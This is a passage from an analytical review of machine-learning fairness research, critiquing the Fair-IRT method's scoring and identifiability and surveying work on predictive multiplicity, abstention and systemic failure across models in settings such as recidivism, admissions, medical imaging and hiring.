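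A less worrying explanation is that, for predicted quantities, the formula for the scores divides the change by the original prediction. The size of the errors suggests that the grades are on a standardised scale, where zero is about average. Suppose that switching sex raises two students' predicted grades by 0.1 each. That is a change of 10% for a student whose original prediction was 1.0, but 500% for one whose prediction was 0.02. Models with such similar errors probably make similar predictions, so the same students would score badly under all of them. The four people might just be students with average predicted grades. Xu and colleagues don't report the predictions, so this is only a possibility, but an agency should rule it out before it investigates anyone.

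The paper also doesn't give the value of the formula's scaling constant. Without it, readers can't convert a score of 0.1 into a change in a student's grade.

A high situation test score means that sex makes little difference to the prediction, whether the predicted grade is good or bad. It therefore doesn't support Xu and colleagues' description of Person 572 as "consistently privileged".

### Does ability improve on a plain average?

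On Adult, ranking the models by ability gives almost the same order as ranking them by average score. The rank correlation is 0.99, and no model moves by more than three places. On Law School, the correlation is 0.93 and the top model changes. XRT_1 leads on ability (0.934 against 0.924 for GBM_5), while GBM_5 leads on average score (0.757 against 0.751). Xu and colleagues name GBM_5 as the fairest model, so they went by average score rather than ability.

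The gap between the two models' average scores is small. If the difference between their scores varied from person to person with a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error of the gap over 1,000 people would be about 0.006, as large as the gap. The paper gives no standard errors for the averages or the abilities, so either model could be the fairer one.

The published averages are probably averages of the observed scores, which makes them a fair benchmark for judging what ability adds. The paper describes them as estimates calculated from the fitted curves, but they can't be, because the curves give any two models of equal ability the same expected scores and therefore the same average. SE_2 and SE_4 both have an ability of 0.851 on Adult, but their published averages are 0.753 and 0.719.

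Ability differs from the average because it gives more weight to people with high discrimination. Researchers see the same effect when they apply IRT to the accuracy of language models. *Position* by Jo and Wilson (2026) compares average accuracy with IRT ability for seven models. The rankings were mostly consistent, but equal accuracy did not always mean equal ability. For example, one model had the same accuracy on two tasks but a higher ability on the task with harder questions. In *Measuring Competency, Not Performance* (2025), models with the same accuracy on medical benchmarks had abilities up to two log-odds units apart. For a question of average discrimination, a two-unit gap is roughly the difference between a 50% and an 88% chance of a correct answer.

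A difference from the average is an improvement only if ability gives the agency accurate information that the average does not. One test would be to fit the curves on some people and check whether ability predicts the models' scores on other people better than the average does. Xu and colleagues report no such test.

IRT has a clearer advantage when test-takers answer different questions, because it can place them all on one scale. It can also make tests shorter. Jo and Wilson found that an adaptive test, which chooses each question based on earlier answers, separated some models more clearly with fewer questions. An agency could use IRT in this way if each company allowed only a limited number of queries. The Fair-IRT experiments tested every model on the same 1,000 people, so they did not use this advantage.

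### One order for everybody

Giving each model a single ability has another drawback. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, point out that when all discriminations are positive, the standard item response model predicts that a more able test-taker does better on every question. Fair-IRT therefore ranks the models by fairness in the same order for everyone, except people with negative discriminations, for whom the order reverses. Among people with positive discriminations, one model cannot be the fairest for older women while another is the fairest for younger women.

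Luo and colleagues show how much this can hide, using 1,348 language models and 5,761 questions. Two of the models differed by only seven correct answers in total. One was better at putting adjectives in order, and the other was better at logical deduction. To capture such differences, Luo and colleagues place each model and each question on a map and subtract the distance between them:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \text{ability of the model} + \text{easiness of the question} - \text{distance between them}$$

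Here $p$ is the probability of a correct answer. Two models can have the same ability but do well on different questions because they are close to different parts of the map. A fairness version could place models near the kinds of people they treat well, which is closer to what the critics of averages wanted. But such a map needs more parameters, and Luo and colleagues estimated theirs from over a thousand models. An agency with 15 or 24 models might do better to average the scores separately for a few kinds of people.

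### What does a score below 0.5 mean?

The most accurate linear model on Adult, GLM_1, has an average score of 0.415. The formula for classifiers has no scaling constant, so this score would mean that switching a person's sex changes the model's predicted probability by 0.585 on average, which is too much to be believable.

About two thirds of the people in Adult are men, and roughly 31% of the men and 11% of the women earn more than \$50,000. A linear classifier trained in the usual way makes average predictions for men and women that are close to these rates. Suppose that being a man raises the prediction. Switching a man's sex can lower his prediction by no more than its own value, which averages 0.31. Switching a woman's sex can raise hers by no more than its distance from 1, which averages 0.89. The average change therefore can't be much more than

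$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times 0.31 + \tfrac{1}{3} \times 0.89 \approx 0.50$$

The limit is about the same if being a woman raises the prediction. Just to reach the limit, a model would have to give every man no chance of a high income if he were a woman, and every woman a 100% chance if she were a man. All four linear models imply average changes above the limit, from 0.56 to 0.62.

The published averages therefore don't seem to come from the published formula alone. Perhaps Xu and colleagues stretched the scores to fill the range from 0 to 1 before they fitted the curves, or took some other step that the paper doesn't mention. The ranking of the models by average score still holds if they stretched all the scores in the same way, but it may not if they stretched each model's scores separately. In either case, a score below 0.5 no longer means that switching sex changes the prediction by more than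 0.5.

The cut-off was arbitrary, although Xu and colleagues say it should normally come from knowledge of the field. Small changes to it can have large effects. On the Rasch estimates, Person 343 passes under 15 of the 24 models with a cut-off of 0.5, under four with 0.7 and under two with 0.8. Person 541 fails under SE_4 with a score of 0.498, just below the 0.5 cut-off. So a count of the models that treat somebody unfairly means little without the scores.

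### Who is responsible for Person 343's scores?

Xu and colleagues also compare the person's term with the model's in the Rasch version to judge where Person 343's unfair treatment comes from. They conclude that the person contributes more under GLM_1 and the model contributes more under the neural network DL_2.

Their own figures contradict the claim about DL_2. Person 343's term is 1.236 and DL_2's is −1.131. DL_2's term is negative, so it reduces the unfairness, and it is smaller in size than the person's. The two terms add up to 0.105, which gives an expected score of 0.47, just below the cut-off.

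The claim about GLM_1 has a more basic problem, which also affected Person 1 in the simulation. Adding a constant to every person's term and subtracting it from every model's term leaves all the expected scores unchanged, so the published algorithm has no basis for choosing among the resulting sets of terms.

The models' 24 published terms average about −1.30, and only one is above zero. Shifting them to average zero would be a natural choice, because each term would then show how a model compares with the rest of the set. The table shows the effect of this shift.

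| | Published | With the average model at zero |
|---|---|---|
| Person 343's term | 1.236 | −0.063 |
| GLM_1's term | −0.049 | 1.250 |
| DL_2's term | −1.131 | 0.168 |
| Total under GLM_1 | 1.187 | 1.187 |
| Total under DL_2 | 0.105 | 0.105 |

In the right-hand column, the unfairness under GLM_1 comes entirely from the model, and Person 343 is very slightly easier to treat fairly than someone with a term of zero. The paper's claim about DL_2 becomes correct and its claim about GLM_1 becomes wrong, even though the data are the same.

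Researchers normally deal with this by fixing the scale. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, add a penalty that pulls the average ability to 0 and the standard deviation to 1. The Fair-IRT paper doesn't mention any such step. Neither does the description of BIRTGD, a public program on the software site PyPI that fits the same beta model by gradient descent. BIRTGD's worked example estimates eight parameters from six scores, so the program evidently returns an answer even when the data can't determine one.

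In principle, fitting the whole beta distribution could determine the constant, because different constants imply the same expected scores but slightly different amounts of scatter around them. For example, an ability of 0.8 with a difficulty of 0.5 gives an expected score of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.23. An ability of 0.9 with a difficulty of 0.69 gives the same expected score but a standard deviation of 0.25. This difference would be a weak and fragile basis for deciding who is to blame.

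The full version of Fair-IRT has the same problem. Adding 1 to the log-odds of every ability and difficulty would turn the Adult range of 0.435 to 0.945 into 0.677 to 0.979 without changing any expected score. Doubling all the log-odds and halving every discrimination would also leave the expected scores unchanged. The order of the models and the sign of each person's discrimination stay the same unless someone reverses the whole scale. But an ability of 0.9 has no meaning by itself, so the agency can't use it as a pass mark or compare it with an ability from another study.

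A person's "difficulty" always depends on what the models do, whereas an exam question can be hard in its own right. Xu and colleagues blame Person 1's characteristics, but they also suggest that high difficulty could point to systemic biases that call for policy changes. They recommend, among other things, that the agency adjust the model when predictions are unfair. This advice is sound and doesn't depend on the split, but an official who reads "difficulty 0.94" in a person's file could easily miss it and look for a fault in the person.

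### Few models, and many of them alike

Fair-IRT estimates two parameters for each person from that person's scores: 24 in the Adult experiment, 15 in the Law School one and 14 in the run on race. Its estimates of the models' abilities are more reliable because each uses 1,000 scores. In an ordinary exam, by contrast, thousands of students may answer a few dozen questions, so the questions' parameters are estimated better than the students' abilities.

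*Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) studied this imbalance in benchmarks for language models, which also have few test-takers and many questions. It took realistic parameters from six benchmarks, simulated response matrices under three common IRT models, and tried to recover the parameters with four estimation methods. Across 18,000 simulated conditions, the classical methods sometimes became too slow to use on large benchmarks. The faster methods could give unreliable results for individual questions and for the ranking of language models when there were few language models or their abilities were far from normally distributed.

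Fair-IRT's sets of models are small, and their abilities are unevenly spread. Thirteen of the 15 Law School models have abilities between 0.83 and 0.93, and the other two are near 0.6. In the Rasch version of the run on race, 13 models have abilities between 0.75 and 0.90, and a linear model is alone at 0.40. That linear model provides the fit's only evidence of how people fare under a much less fair model, so if its result for someone is odd, that person's whole curve will tilt.

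The simulation results don't apply directly to Fair-IRT. Jiang and colleagues tested other estimation methods, and a situation test score carries more information than a right or wrong answer. Part of the usual trouble with uneven abilities also comes from software that assumes abilities are normally distributed. According to *How Common Are Estimated Latent-Distribution Departures From Normality* (2026), this is the conventional default, and the choice of distribution can affect the estimates for both questions and test-takers. Fair-IRT's published algorithm makes no such assumption about the models. The simulations are still a good reason to expect that the people's parameters, which single out individuals, are the weakest part of a Fair-IRT analysis. Xu and colleagues could have checked this by repeating the fit with a few models left out, but they report no such check.

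The effective number of models is even smaller, because many of them are similar. Ten of the 15 Law School models use gradient boosting, as do ten of the 14 in the run on race. All the models in an experiment come from one software package and one dataset, and a stacked ensemble combines other models. IRT assumes that the scores vary independently once ability, difficulty and discrimination are accounted for. If ten similar models share a quirk that affects one person, the fit treats it as ten separate pieces of evidence, and the person appears to have a high difficulty.

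Land and Bikel guarded against this when they chose 114 language models for their study. They left out models so that the correlation between any two remaining models' right and wrong answers was below 0.8. An agency could do the same with situation test scores, but it might have few models left. Companies that buy their models from the same vendor would cause the same problem outside the laboratory.

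Land and Bikel's results are also somewhat encouraging for Fair-IRT. They looked for questions that abler models get wrong more often, the equivalent of a person with negative discrimination. Of the 200 questions their method ranked as most suspicious, 95% had a wrong answer in the key, according to a separate check by other AI models. Reversed patterns can therefore be a reliable signal. But Land and Bikel also found that an ordinary fit could settle on the wrong curve, so they fitted each question twice, once assuming the strongest models would get it right and once assuming they would get it wrong, and compared the results. The agency could do something similar for people by fitting a rising curve and a falling curve to each person's scores, and investigating only if the falling one fits clearly better.

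The Fair-IRT paper mentions that all its experiments included people with negative discrimination parameters. It doesn't describe these people or examine why fairer models treated them worse, so it is unclear whether the method found a real pattern or a fitting error.

### One metric and one attribute at a time

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the framework handles only one fairness metric and one protected attribute at a time. An agency that cares about both sex and race would have to run it twice and would get two abilities for each model. Neither run would detect a model that is fair to women and to black people in general but unfair to black women. The situation test score also requires an attribute with two values, so for the run on race, Xu and colleagues must have merged or dropped some of the five racial categories in Adult, but they don't describe how.

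The choice of metric can matter as much as the choice of attribute. In another run, Xu and colleagues replaced the situation test score with the equalised score, which also takes account of the true outcome. The gradient boosting model GBM_g5 ranked eighth out of 14 in the run on race and first in this one. The comparison is loose, because they may have retrained the models between runs and reused the names, and the paper is unclear about whether the protected attribute was race in both. They present the two runs as evidence that the framework generalises, but don't examine whether the same models come out as fair in both.

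They plan to extend Fair-IRT to several dimensions to measure fairness and accuracy together. This would help expose models that are fair only because they make little use of any input. XRT_1 on Law School would be worth checking for this because it has the highest ability and the largest error. They also plan to apply the method to models with built-in fairness corrections, which none of the models in these experiments had. As of December 2026, the group does not seem to have published a follow-up on either plan.

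## How much does a person's outcome depend on which of several similar models is used?

Predictive multiplicity occurs when similarly good models make different predictions about the same person. Even when one developer trains the same kind of model twice, with a new random seed or a slightly different sample of past applicants, the two models usually make different predictions for some applicants. The firm deploys one of the models, and those applicants never learn that the other existed.

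### Counting votes about one person

Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, measure this with self-consistency, the probability that two models from the same training process agree about a given person. They train $B$ models, each on a random resample of the training data, and run all of them on the same person. If $B_0$ models predict one outcome and $B_1$ the other, then

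$$\text{self-consistency} = 1 - \frac{2B_0B_1}{B(B-1)}$$

There are $B(B-1)$ ways to draw one model and then a different one, and the two disagree in $2B_0B_1$ of them. The table gives the result for several splits of 101 models.

| Models on each side | Self-consistency |
|---|---|
| 0 and 101 | 1.00 |
| 5 and 96 | 0.90 |
| 18 and 83 | 0.70 |
| 30 and 71 | 0.58 |
| 50 and 51 | 0.495 |

The minimum is slightly below 0.5 because a model can't be paired with itself. When the models split 50 to 51, each model in the group of 50 agrees with 49 others and disagrees with 51.

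The formula doesn't use the true outcome, so 101 models that all make the same mistake about someone have perfect self-consistency.

### Coin flips behind small gaps

Cooper and colleagues trained 101 random forests on COMPAS, a dataset on criminal defendants, for each of ten splits into training and test data. About half of the defendants had a self-consistency below 0.7, which means that at least 19 of the 101 forests predicted differently from the majority. For nearly a quarter, the forests were almost evenly divided, so the prediction was effectively arbitrary. The average gaps in error rates between white and non-white defendants were still fairly small, so an auditor who looked only at those gaps would have had no reason to suspect that the forests disagreed so much about individuals.

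In the COMPAS data, white and non-white defendants had almost the same distribution of self-consistency. In the Adult census data, most people scored above 0.9, but men's predictions were less stable than women's. The share of men at or below a given level of self-consistency differed from the share of women by 12.7 percentage points, averaged over all the levels that 101 models can produce. The same measure gave a difference of 0.7 points between the racial groups in COMPAS. Men's predictions were less stable probably because few women in Adult have high incomes, so the forests can predict a low income for most women and rarely be wrong.

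### Letting the models abstain

Taking a majority vote of all 101 models usually improves accuracy, but a vote of 51 to 50 could easily have gone the other way with another 101 models. Cooper and colleagues therefore have the ensemble return the majority's prediction only if self-consistency reaches a chosen level, and otherwise abstain. They used 0.75, which requires at least 87 of the 101 models to agree.

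On Adult, a single forest was wrong about 17% of people on average. The abstaining ensemble was wrong about 8% of the people it classified, and the error rate among those it left out was close to 40%, so it must have left out roughly a quarter of the people. On COMPAS, it would give no prediction for almost half of the defendants.

A second version abstains less often. It replaces each of the 101 models with an ensemble that predicts by majority vote, and these ensembles are more alike than the single models. On Adult, this reduced the difference between men's and women's abstention rates, but the error rate among the people it classified rose to 14%.

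### Are the standard benchmarks fair after all?

Cooper and colleagues report that most of the field's benchmark datasets are close to fair once arbitrariness is taken into account, even without debiasing. Adult was one of two exceptions. The finding also held on much larger datasets, including one of 244,107 mortgage applications from New York. They conclude that many published fairness gaps reflect chance from training only a handful of models, and that debiasing is often unnecessary on these datasets.

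The gaps are small mainly because they are averages over many models, some of which favour one group and some the other. Cooper and colleagues report that individual models had radically different error rates for each group. Abstention doesn't explain the small gaps, because on COMPAS with logistic regression the average gap in false positive rates was 2.1 percentage points for single models and 3.0 for the ensemble that abstains more. A court that deploys one model faces that model's gap, not the average, so the result is stronger evidence against judging a method by a few models than against auditing the model in use.

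On Adult, the gap between men's and women's rates of missed high earners shrank from 6.3 points to 4.1. But the men's rate fell from 11.6% to 7.6% and the women's from 5.3% to 3.5%, so the men's rate was still about 2.2 times the women's.

These rates also look odd. If the forests missed so few high earners but were wrong about 17% of people overall, they must have labelled nearly a fifth of the low earners as high earners, a strange imbalance for models trained in the ordinary way. The figures make more sense as shares of *all* men and *all* women. On that reading, the single forests missed about 37% of high-earning men and 48% of high-earning women, a wider gap that runs against women. Cooper and colleagues define the rates in the usual way, so this is only an inference from the arithmetic. But if it is right, their small gaps aren't the ones that equal opportunity and equalised odds refer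 to, and anyone relying on the claim should recalculate them first.

### When fairness constraints add disagreement

A fairness requirement can increase multiplicity even though it rules out some models, as Long, Hsu and colleagues (2023) found in *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*. They trained ten models on the same data, varying only the random seed, and then applied debiasing methods to each. For each person, they measured the spread of the ten scores.

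Random forests trained to predict US high school students' performance mostly agreed before debiasing. Afterwards, predictions were consistent for roughly half the students, but for 20% they were comparable to a coin flip. In another task, models predicted results in a Brazilian university entrance exam, with race as the protected attribute. Debiasing cut the average size of the two equalised-odds gaps from 0.28 to 0.04, while accuracy fell only from 67% to 66%, an excellent result on the usual metrics. But with two of the methods, EGR and reject option classification, scores became more stable for half of the people and much less stable for the other half. This side effect isn't inevitable, since a third method produced models that agreed on 90% of people.

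A fairness constraint can increase the number of equally good models. Suppose a school admits everyone who scores above a cut-off on one test. The most accurate cut-off is 0, but it produces a fairness gap of 0.15, and the rules allow at most 0.10. The school has to move the cut-off, and it may find that one position above 0 and another below it are equally accurate and equally fair. The constraint has then replaced a single best model with two, which disagree about every student who scores between the two cut-offs.

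There is no general limit on how many people can get conflicting predictions from similar models. Long and colleagues prove that ten models can each have a 10% error rate in every group, and so be equally accurate across groups, yet together give conflicting predictions about every person. This happens if each model makes its mistakes on a different tenth of each group.

However, part of the measured increase may come from the choice of measure. If two models give a person scores of 0.48 and 0.52, the scores are close, but the decision reverses at a 0.5 threshold. Debiased models tend to give scores near 0 or 1, and some methods output only 0 or 1, so the same reversal counts as the widest possible spread or close to it. Some people whose decisions seem to have become unstable after debiasing may therefore have had unstable decisions before it. Still, the finding fits well with the FRAME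 experiments, in which some debiasing methods changed different people's decisions on every run.

Long and colleagues' remedy is to average the scores of several debiased models. The spread among the least stable people fell to the level of the original forests when they averaged 17 models for the US students and 30 for the Brazilian exam. The averaged models also stayed fair, although nothing guarantees this in general. The theory behind the remedy is much more cautious than these numbers suggest. With equal weights, the chance that two separate averages of $m$ models differ by at least $\nu$ for a given person is at most

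$$4e^{-\nu^2 m/2}$$

To guarantee a difference below 0.1 with 95% probability, $m$ would have to be nearly 900.

Averaging also can't settle the closest cases. If models score a person 0 and 1 equally often, the average of 30 models will typically be within about 0.09 of 0.5. That average is more stable than a single model's score, but the decision is still equally likely to go either way.

### How common are unstable predictions?

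How much a person's outcome depends on the choice of model varies enormously between tasks. For *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 1,500 neural networks on five kinds of medical image, with 50 copies for each combination of dataset and network design. The copies differed only in the random starting values of their last layer.

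A case counted as unstable if even one of the 50 copies gave a different prediction from the others. By this definition, 1.2% of blood cell images were unstable for one design, and 50% of breast ultrasounds were unstable for another. The ultrasound data had only 546 training images, which partly explains the instability. Because the definition is so strict, the 50% can't be compared with the quarter of COMPAS defendants whose predictions were close to even.

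Choosing the best copy by its results on the validation images helped little, because those results poorly predicted results on the test images. In the 20 main combinations, Lockfisch and colleagues could statistically separate only two of the 1,000 copies from the best copy in the same set. Their main test is not very sensitive. A more sensitive test, which compared the copies image by image, found many more differences, but in every combination some copies still could not be distinguished from the best.

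More accurate models tended to be more stable. Moving to a larger network raised accuracy on the breast ultrasounds from 84.7% to 89.1%, and the networks agreed unanimously on another 12.8% of cases. Where a larger network didn't improve accuracy, stability hardly changed. But even when accuracy improved, the larger networks did worse for some patients, giving them inconsistent diagnoses when every small network had been correct.

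Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, found much less instability in a setting similar to that of COMPAS. They used records of 17,542 prison releases in Catalonia, where a risk tool called RisCanvi has informed decisions about inmates since 2009. They built 78 simple scoring models with similar accuracy and similar error gaps between groups. On average, two of these models agreed on 91% of people, and all 78 agreed on nearly 70%.

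For comparison, they worked out the lowest agreement that any set of models with a given average error rate could have. Two models can disagree about a yes-or-no outcome only if exactly one of them is wrong, so disagreement is greatest when the errors are spread evenly over everybody. For a large set of models with an average error rate of $e$, the minimum is close to

$$1 - 2e(1-e)$$

Similar scoring models in the study were wrong about 35% of people, which gives a minimum of about 0.54. The observed value of 0.91 is far higher because the models were mostly wrong about the same people, even though they weighted the inputs quite differently.

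This is good evidence that many equally good models can exist without widespread arbitrariness, but it doesn't show that recidivism prediction is stable in general. All 78 models added up points for each characteristic, and Singh and Castillo required that adverse characteristics never lower the score and that progress in rehabilitation never raise it. Cooper and colleagues' forests had no such restrictions and were also trained on different resamples of the data. Self-consistency was also uneven among the inmates. If 70% of them have a self-consistency of 1 and the overall average is 0.91, the other 30% average only about 0.70.

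For those people, Singh and Castillo propose giving each inmate the lowest risk score that any of the 78 models produces, citing the legal principle that doubt should favour the defendant. Inmates can't see the other models or ask for a different one, so the rule in effect chooses the most favourable model for them. Each score still comes from a single model that staff can read, unlike an averaged score.

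| On people released in 2019 | Typical single model | Lowest-risk rule |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 64.6% | 71.2% |
| Non-reoffenders labelled as likely to reoffend | 43.0% | 27.8% |
| Reoffenders labelled as unlikely to reoffend | 17.0% | 31.1% |

The gain in accuracy is partly due to the data. About 55% of the people in the training records reoffended, compared with 29% of those released in 2019, so the single models predicted reoffending too often and almost any lenient rule would have improved accuracy. Each added model also makes the rule more lenient, because it can lower a person's score but never raise it. The choice of which models to include therefore affects public safety.

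### Does the disagreement reach the final decision?

In many organisations a model only advises a person, who may ignore it. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, studied this using 19,545 real applications to a selective US university. They trained two models to predict admission, one on the previous year's applicants and one on the previous two years'. Each scored every applicant from 1 to 10. The models performed about equally well, but they gave different scores to 73.2% of applicants, though a little under half of these differed by only one point. For each application, they randomly chose which model's score to show to the admissions officers.

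Among the 14,305 applicants with two different scores, those whose officers saw the higher one were 0.42 percentage points more likely to get in. The difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval about −0.2 to 1.1 points). Larger disagreements between the models didn't produce larger or more consistent effects.

Lee and colleagues reasonably conclude that the officers were not following the score mechanically. But only about 4.2% of these applicants got in, so an effect of one percentage point, which the experiment can't quite exclude, would raise an applicant's chances by about a quarter. The officers may have given the score little weight or sensibly ignored small differences in it, and the experiment can't distinguish the two. The university had also told them to treat the score as a rough guide to where to focus, and it never used the score as a cut-off. If a lender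 automatically rejects everyone below a threshold, even a small difference in score can change the outcome.

### One model, many wordings

A language model can give inconsistent decisions without any retraining. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) took 1,000 complaints about US financial firms and had language models rewrite each one in 36 styles that kept the facts but varied the writer's apparent age, education, social class and location. Two small, older OpenAI models and Jev, a model that returns probabilities, then decided whether the complainant should get money.

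Complaints written in styles associated with older, college-educated and better-off writers did slightly better overall, but no gap between groups in the share awarded money exceeded half a percentage point. Two versions of the same complaint got different decisions about money 3.8% of the time from GPT-4o-mini, 6.3% from GPT-5-mini and 2.6% to 3.3% from Jev.

These percentages seem low because most complaints get no money in any version. GPT-4o-mini awarded money to 8.6% of the rewritten complaints. If it awarded money to one version, the chance that it would refuse another version of the same complaint was therefore about 22%. For GPT-5-mini, it was about 28%.

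Some rewrites changed a relevant fact. Two other language models checked a sample of the rewrites, and one flagged 3.3% while the other flagged 11.7%. Most of the instability remained after excluding the flagged rewrites.

Priest tried rewriting every complaint in one plain style before the decision. This cut GPT-4o-mini's education and class gaps by about 90%, but it reversed two of Jev's gaps and didn't make individual decisions detectably more stable. Priest also tried taking a majority vote over three standard styles, which reduced GPT-4o-mini's conflicting decisions only from 4.1% to 3.6%, a change that could be due to chance.

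### Is an arbitrary decision an unfair one?

Randomness alone doesn't make a decision unfair. Dwork and colleagues proposed random selection as a way to treat similar applicants similarly. When a firm has one opening and two equally good candidates, a lottery is a reasonable way to choose.

The randomness of training is a poor substitute for a lottery. Nobody announces it or sets the odds, and it happens only once, when the developer trains the model. Someone rejected by bad luck will be rejected again if they reapply to the same model with the same details. The firm will also usually attribute the decision to the person's record, even though a different random seed would have produced the opposite decision from the same record. The firm therefore fails to give a true reason, which would be objectionable even if it affected every group equally.

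Lockfisch and colleagues cite Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman's argument that an isolated arbitrary decision is a moral problem only if some other right requires non-arbitrary treatment. They think patients have such a right, because consent means little if the diagnosis depends on a random seed. Defendants have a similar claim to due process. A job applicant's claim against a private firm is weaker, especially if other employers use different models, because the applicant may do better elsewhere. Disagreement between models can even protect people from being rejected by all of them.

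Arbitrariness becomes discrimination in the more familiar sense when it affects one group more than another, as it did men in the Adult dataset. This seems uncommon in the benchmark data but is easy to check by comparing the groups' distributions of self-consistency.

### What abstention costs the person left undecided

Refusing to predict prevents an arbitrary choice between similar models from deciding a person's outcome, but it leaves the person without an answer. The consequences depend on what happens while they wait. A patient may get a specialist's opinion a few days later, but for a defendant in custody or a family waiting for a benefit, a delay has much the same effect as an unfavourable decision.

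Cooper and colleagues argue that passing such cases to another process is better than guessing, and that the model would often have been wrong about these people anyway. On the Adult dataset, though, the other process would have to be wrong about fewer than 40% of them to reduce total errors. They didn't test such a process, and human reviewers may well disagree about the same cases as the models. The ensemble's 8% error rate also can't fairly be compared with the single forest's 17%, because it leaves out the hardest cases.

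Abstention can affect some groups more than others. On Adult, the ensemble abstained more often for men, which Cooper and colleagues consider arguably better than giving one group less accurate and more arbitrary predictions. Priest cites earlier research showing that abstention can widen disparities between groups, but found no such effect when referring the 20% of complaints about which Jev was least certain. Abstaining only when models disagree also misses the errors they share. In Lockfisch and colleagues' study of chest X-rays, ensembles that predicted only when all their members agreed still misdiagnosed some patients every time, so abstention would never have sent those patients to a doctor for review.

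## Who is failed by every system they encounter?

When similar models disagree about someone, that person may do better with a different model, but switching doesn't help someone whom every model gets wrong. The models' error rates don't show how many such people there are. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with three firms and ten great candidates. In the first version, all three firms wrongly reject the same two candidates. In the second, each firm wrongly rejects a different two. Every firm has an error rate of 20% in both versions, but two people get no offers in the first, while everyone gets at least two in the second.

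### Counting one person's failures

Toups and colleagues record these results in a failure matrix, the transpose of a response matrix, with a row for each person and a column for each model or human decision-maker. A cell holds 1 if the decision-maker fails the person and 0 otherwise. A person's row is their outcome profile, and a row of all 1s is a systemic failure. Toups and colleagues count wrong predictions as failures, while studies of hiring usually count rejections.

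Inaccurate models will sometimes fail the same person by accident, so researchers need a baseline. The usual one assumes that models fail independently. If model $j$ fails a share $f_j$ of all people, then

$$P(\text{all } k \text{ models fail a person}) = f_1 \times f_2 \times \dots \times f_k$$

For the three firms this is 0.2³ = 0.008, or 0.08 people out of ten. The first version of the example has two such people, 25 times as many.

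Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) introduced this ratio of observed to expected systemic failures in *Picking on the Same Person* as a measure of how far models "homogenize" outcomes. A ratio of 1 means that the models fail together no more often than independent ones would. The ratio can go much higher for accurate models. If two models fail exactly the same people, the ratio is 5 when each has an error rate of 20% and 100 when each has an error rate of 1%. A large ratio can therefore describe very few people, so it is best read alongside the systemic failure rate.

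### Three commercial systems at a time

The first broad measurement used an existing audit of commercial systems from companies including Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Baidu. The systems recognised emotions in faces, recognised spoken commands, or judged whether a text was positive or negative. Toups and colleagues compared three systems on each of eleven datasets. The table shows four of the datasets, and its last column is the product of the three systems' error rates.

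| Dataset | Most accurate system's error rate | All three wrong | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFNET (faces) | 27.7% | 17.8% | 3.2% |
| DIGIT (speech) | 21.7% | 12.9% | 2.7% |
| WAIMAI (reviews) | 11.0% | 6.5% | 0.3% |
| AMNIST (speech) | 1.5% | 0.2% | 0.001% |

On all eleven datasets, systemic failures were more common than the baseline predicts. The systemic failure rate was often around half the error rate of the most accurate system, so when that system got a case wrong, there was often a roughly even chance that both of the others did too.

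Each row of data here is a photograph, recording or review, so the data don't track people over time. A system that misclassifies someone's expression in one photograph may classify it correctly in the next.

The audit covered 2020 to 2022, so Toups and colleagues could also check who benefited when a system improved. Amazon's error rate on WAIMAI fell by 2.5 percentage points in a year. The new version corrected about 670 mistakes, including 78 on reviews that both rivals also got wrong. But it made new mistakes on 78 other reviews that both rivals got wrong, so the number of systemic failures didn't change.

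Across all the improvements in the audit, cases that both other systems got wrong made up 27% of the mistakes available to correct but, on average, only 10% of the corrections. A shared mistake was therefore only about 30% as likely to be corrected as a mistake that at least one rival avoided. Developers didn't necessarily neglect anyone, since a mistake that three companies make is probably harder to fix than one that only a single company makes. But a falling error rate is poor evidence of progress for people whom every system fails.

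### Skin lesions and skin tone

Toups and colleagues also analysed how two well-known models and two board-certified dermatologists had classified 656 images of skin lesions that a biopsy had shown to be malignant or benign. The two models both misclassified the same image about 8.2 percentage points more often than if their errors were independent on the darkest skin, and 1.5 points less often on the lightest. The dermatologists showed no significant difference by skin tone.

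The dermatologists' failures coincided more than the models' did for every skin tone, so it would be wrong to conclude that patients with dark skin are safer with the doctors. Both dermatologists were wrong on 155 images, or 24%. Their average error rate was 35%, so independent mistakes would have coincided on at most 12%. A second doctor's opinion was therefore less useful than it would have been if the mistakes were independent, whatever the patient's skin tone.

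The sample is also small, with a couple of hundred images per skin tone, so the standard error on a systemic failure rate is about three percentage points. The figure for the lightest skin is therefore indistinguishable from zero. The figure for the darkest skin is probably real, but it describes only one pair of models.

### Four million job applications

The best evidence about real people comes from hiring. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), Bommasani, Bana and colleagues obtained records from pymetrics, which screens job applicants for other firms. The records cover 3,372,132 applicants, 4,197,168 applications and 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

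Applicants play 12 or 16 online games designed to measure traits such as willingness to take risks, altruism and planning ability. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 of the firm's current employees in the role from random people in its database. Pymetrics recommends applicants who score above 0.5, which about 58% do. The researchers couldn't observe the employers' final decisions. They treat the lack of a recommendation as a rejection because an average position attracts 2,404 applications and few employers would read them all.

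Across all positions pooled together, the system appears to have no serious racial disparity. The models recommended 58.3% of applications from white applicants, 56.8% from Hispanic applicants, 53.3% from Asian applicants and 52.5% from black applicants. The lowest impact ratio is 0.525/0.583 = 0.90, above the four-fifths cut-off of 0.80.

But a pooled ratio can hide positions where one group does badly, because other positions offset them. Bommasani and colleagues therefore recalculated the ratio for each position. They counted adverse impact only where the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant.

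| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions with enough data | 772 | 883 |
| Positions with adverse impact | 82 (10.6%) | 47 (5.3%) |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Extra recommendations if the group had matched the most-selected group there | 11,513 | 29,320 |

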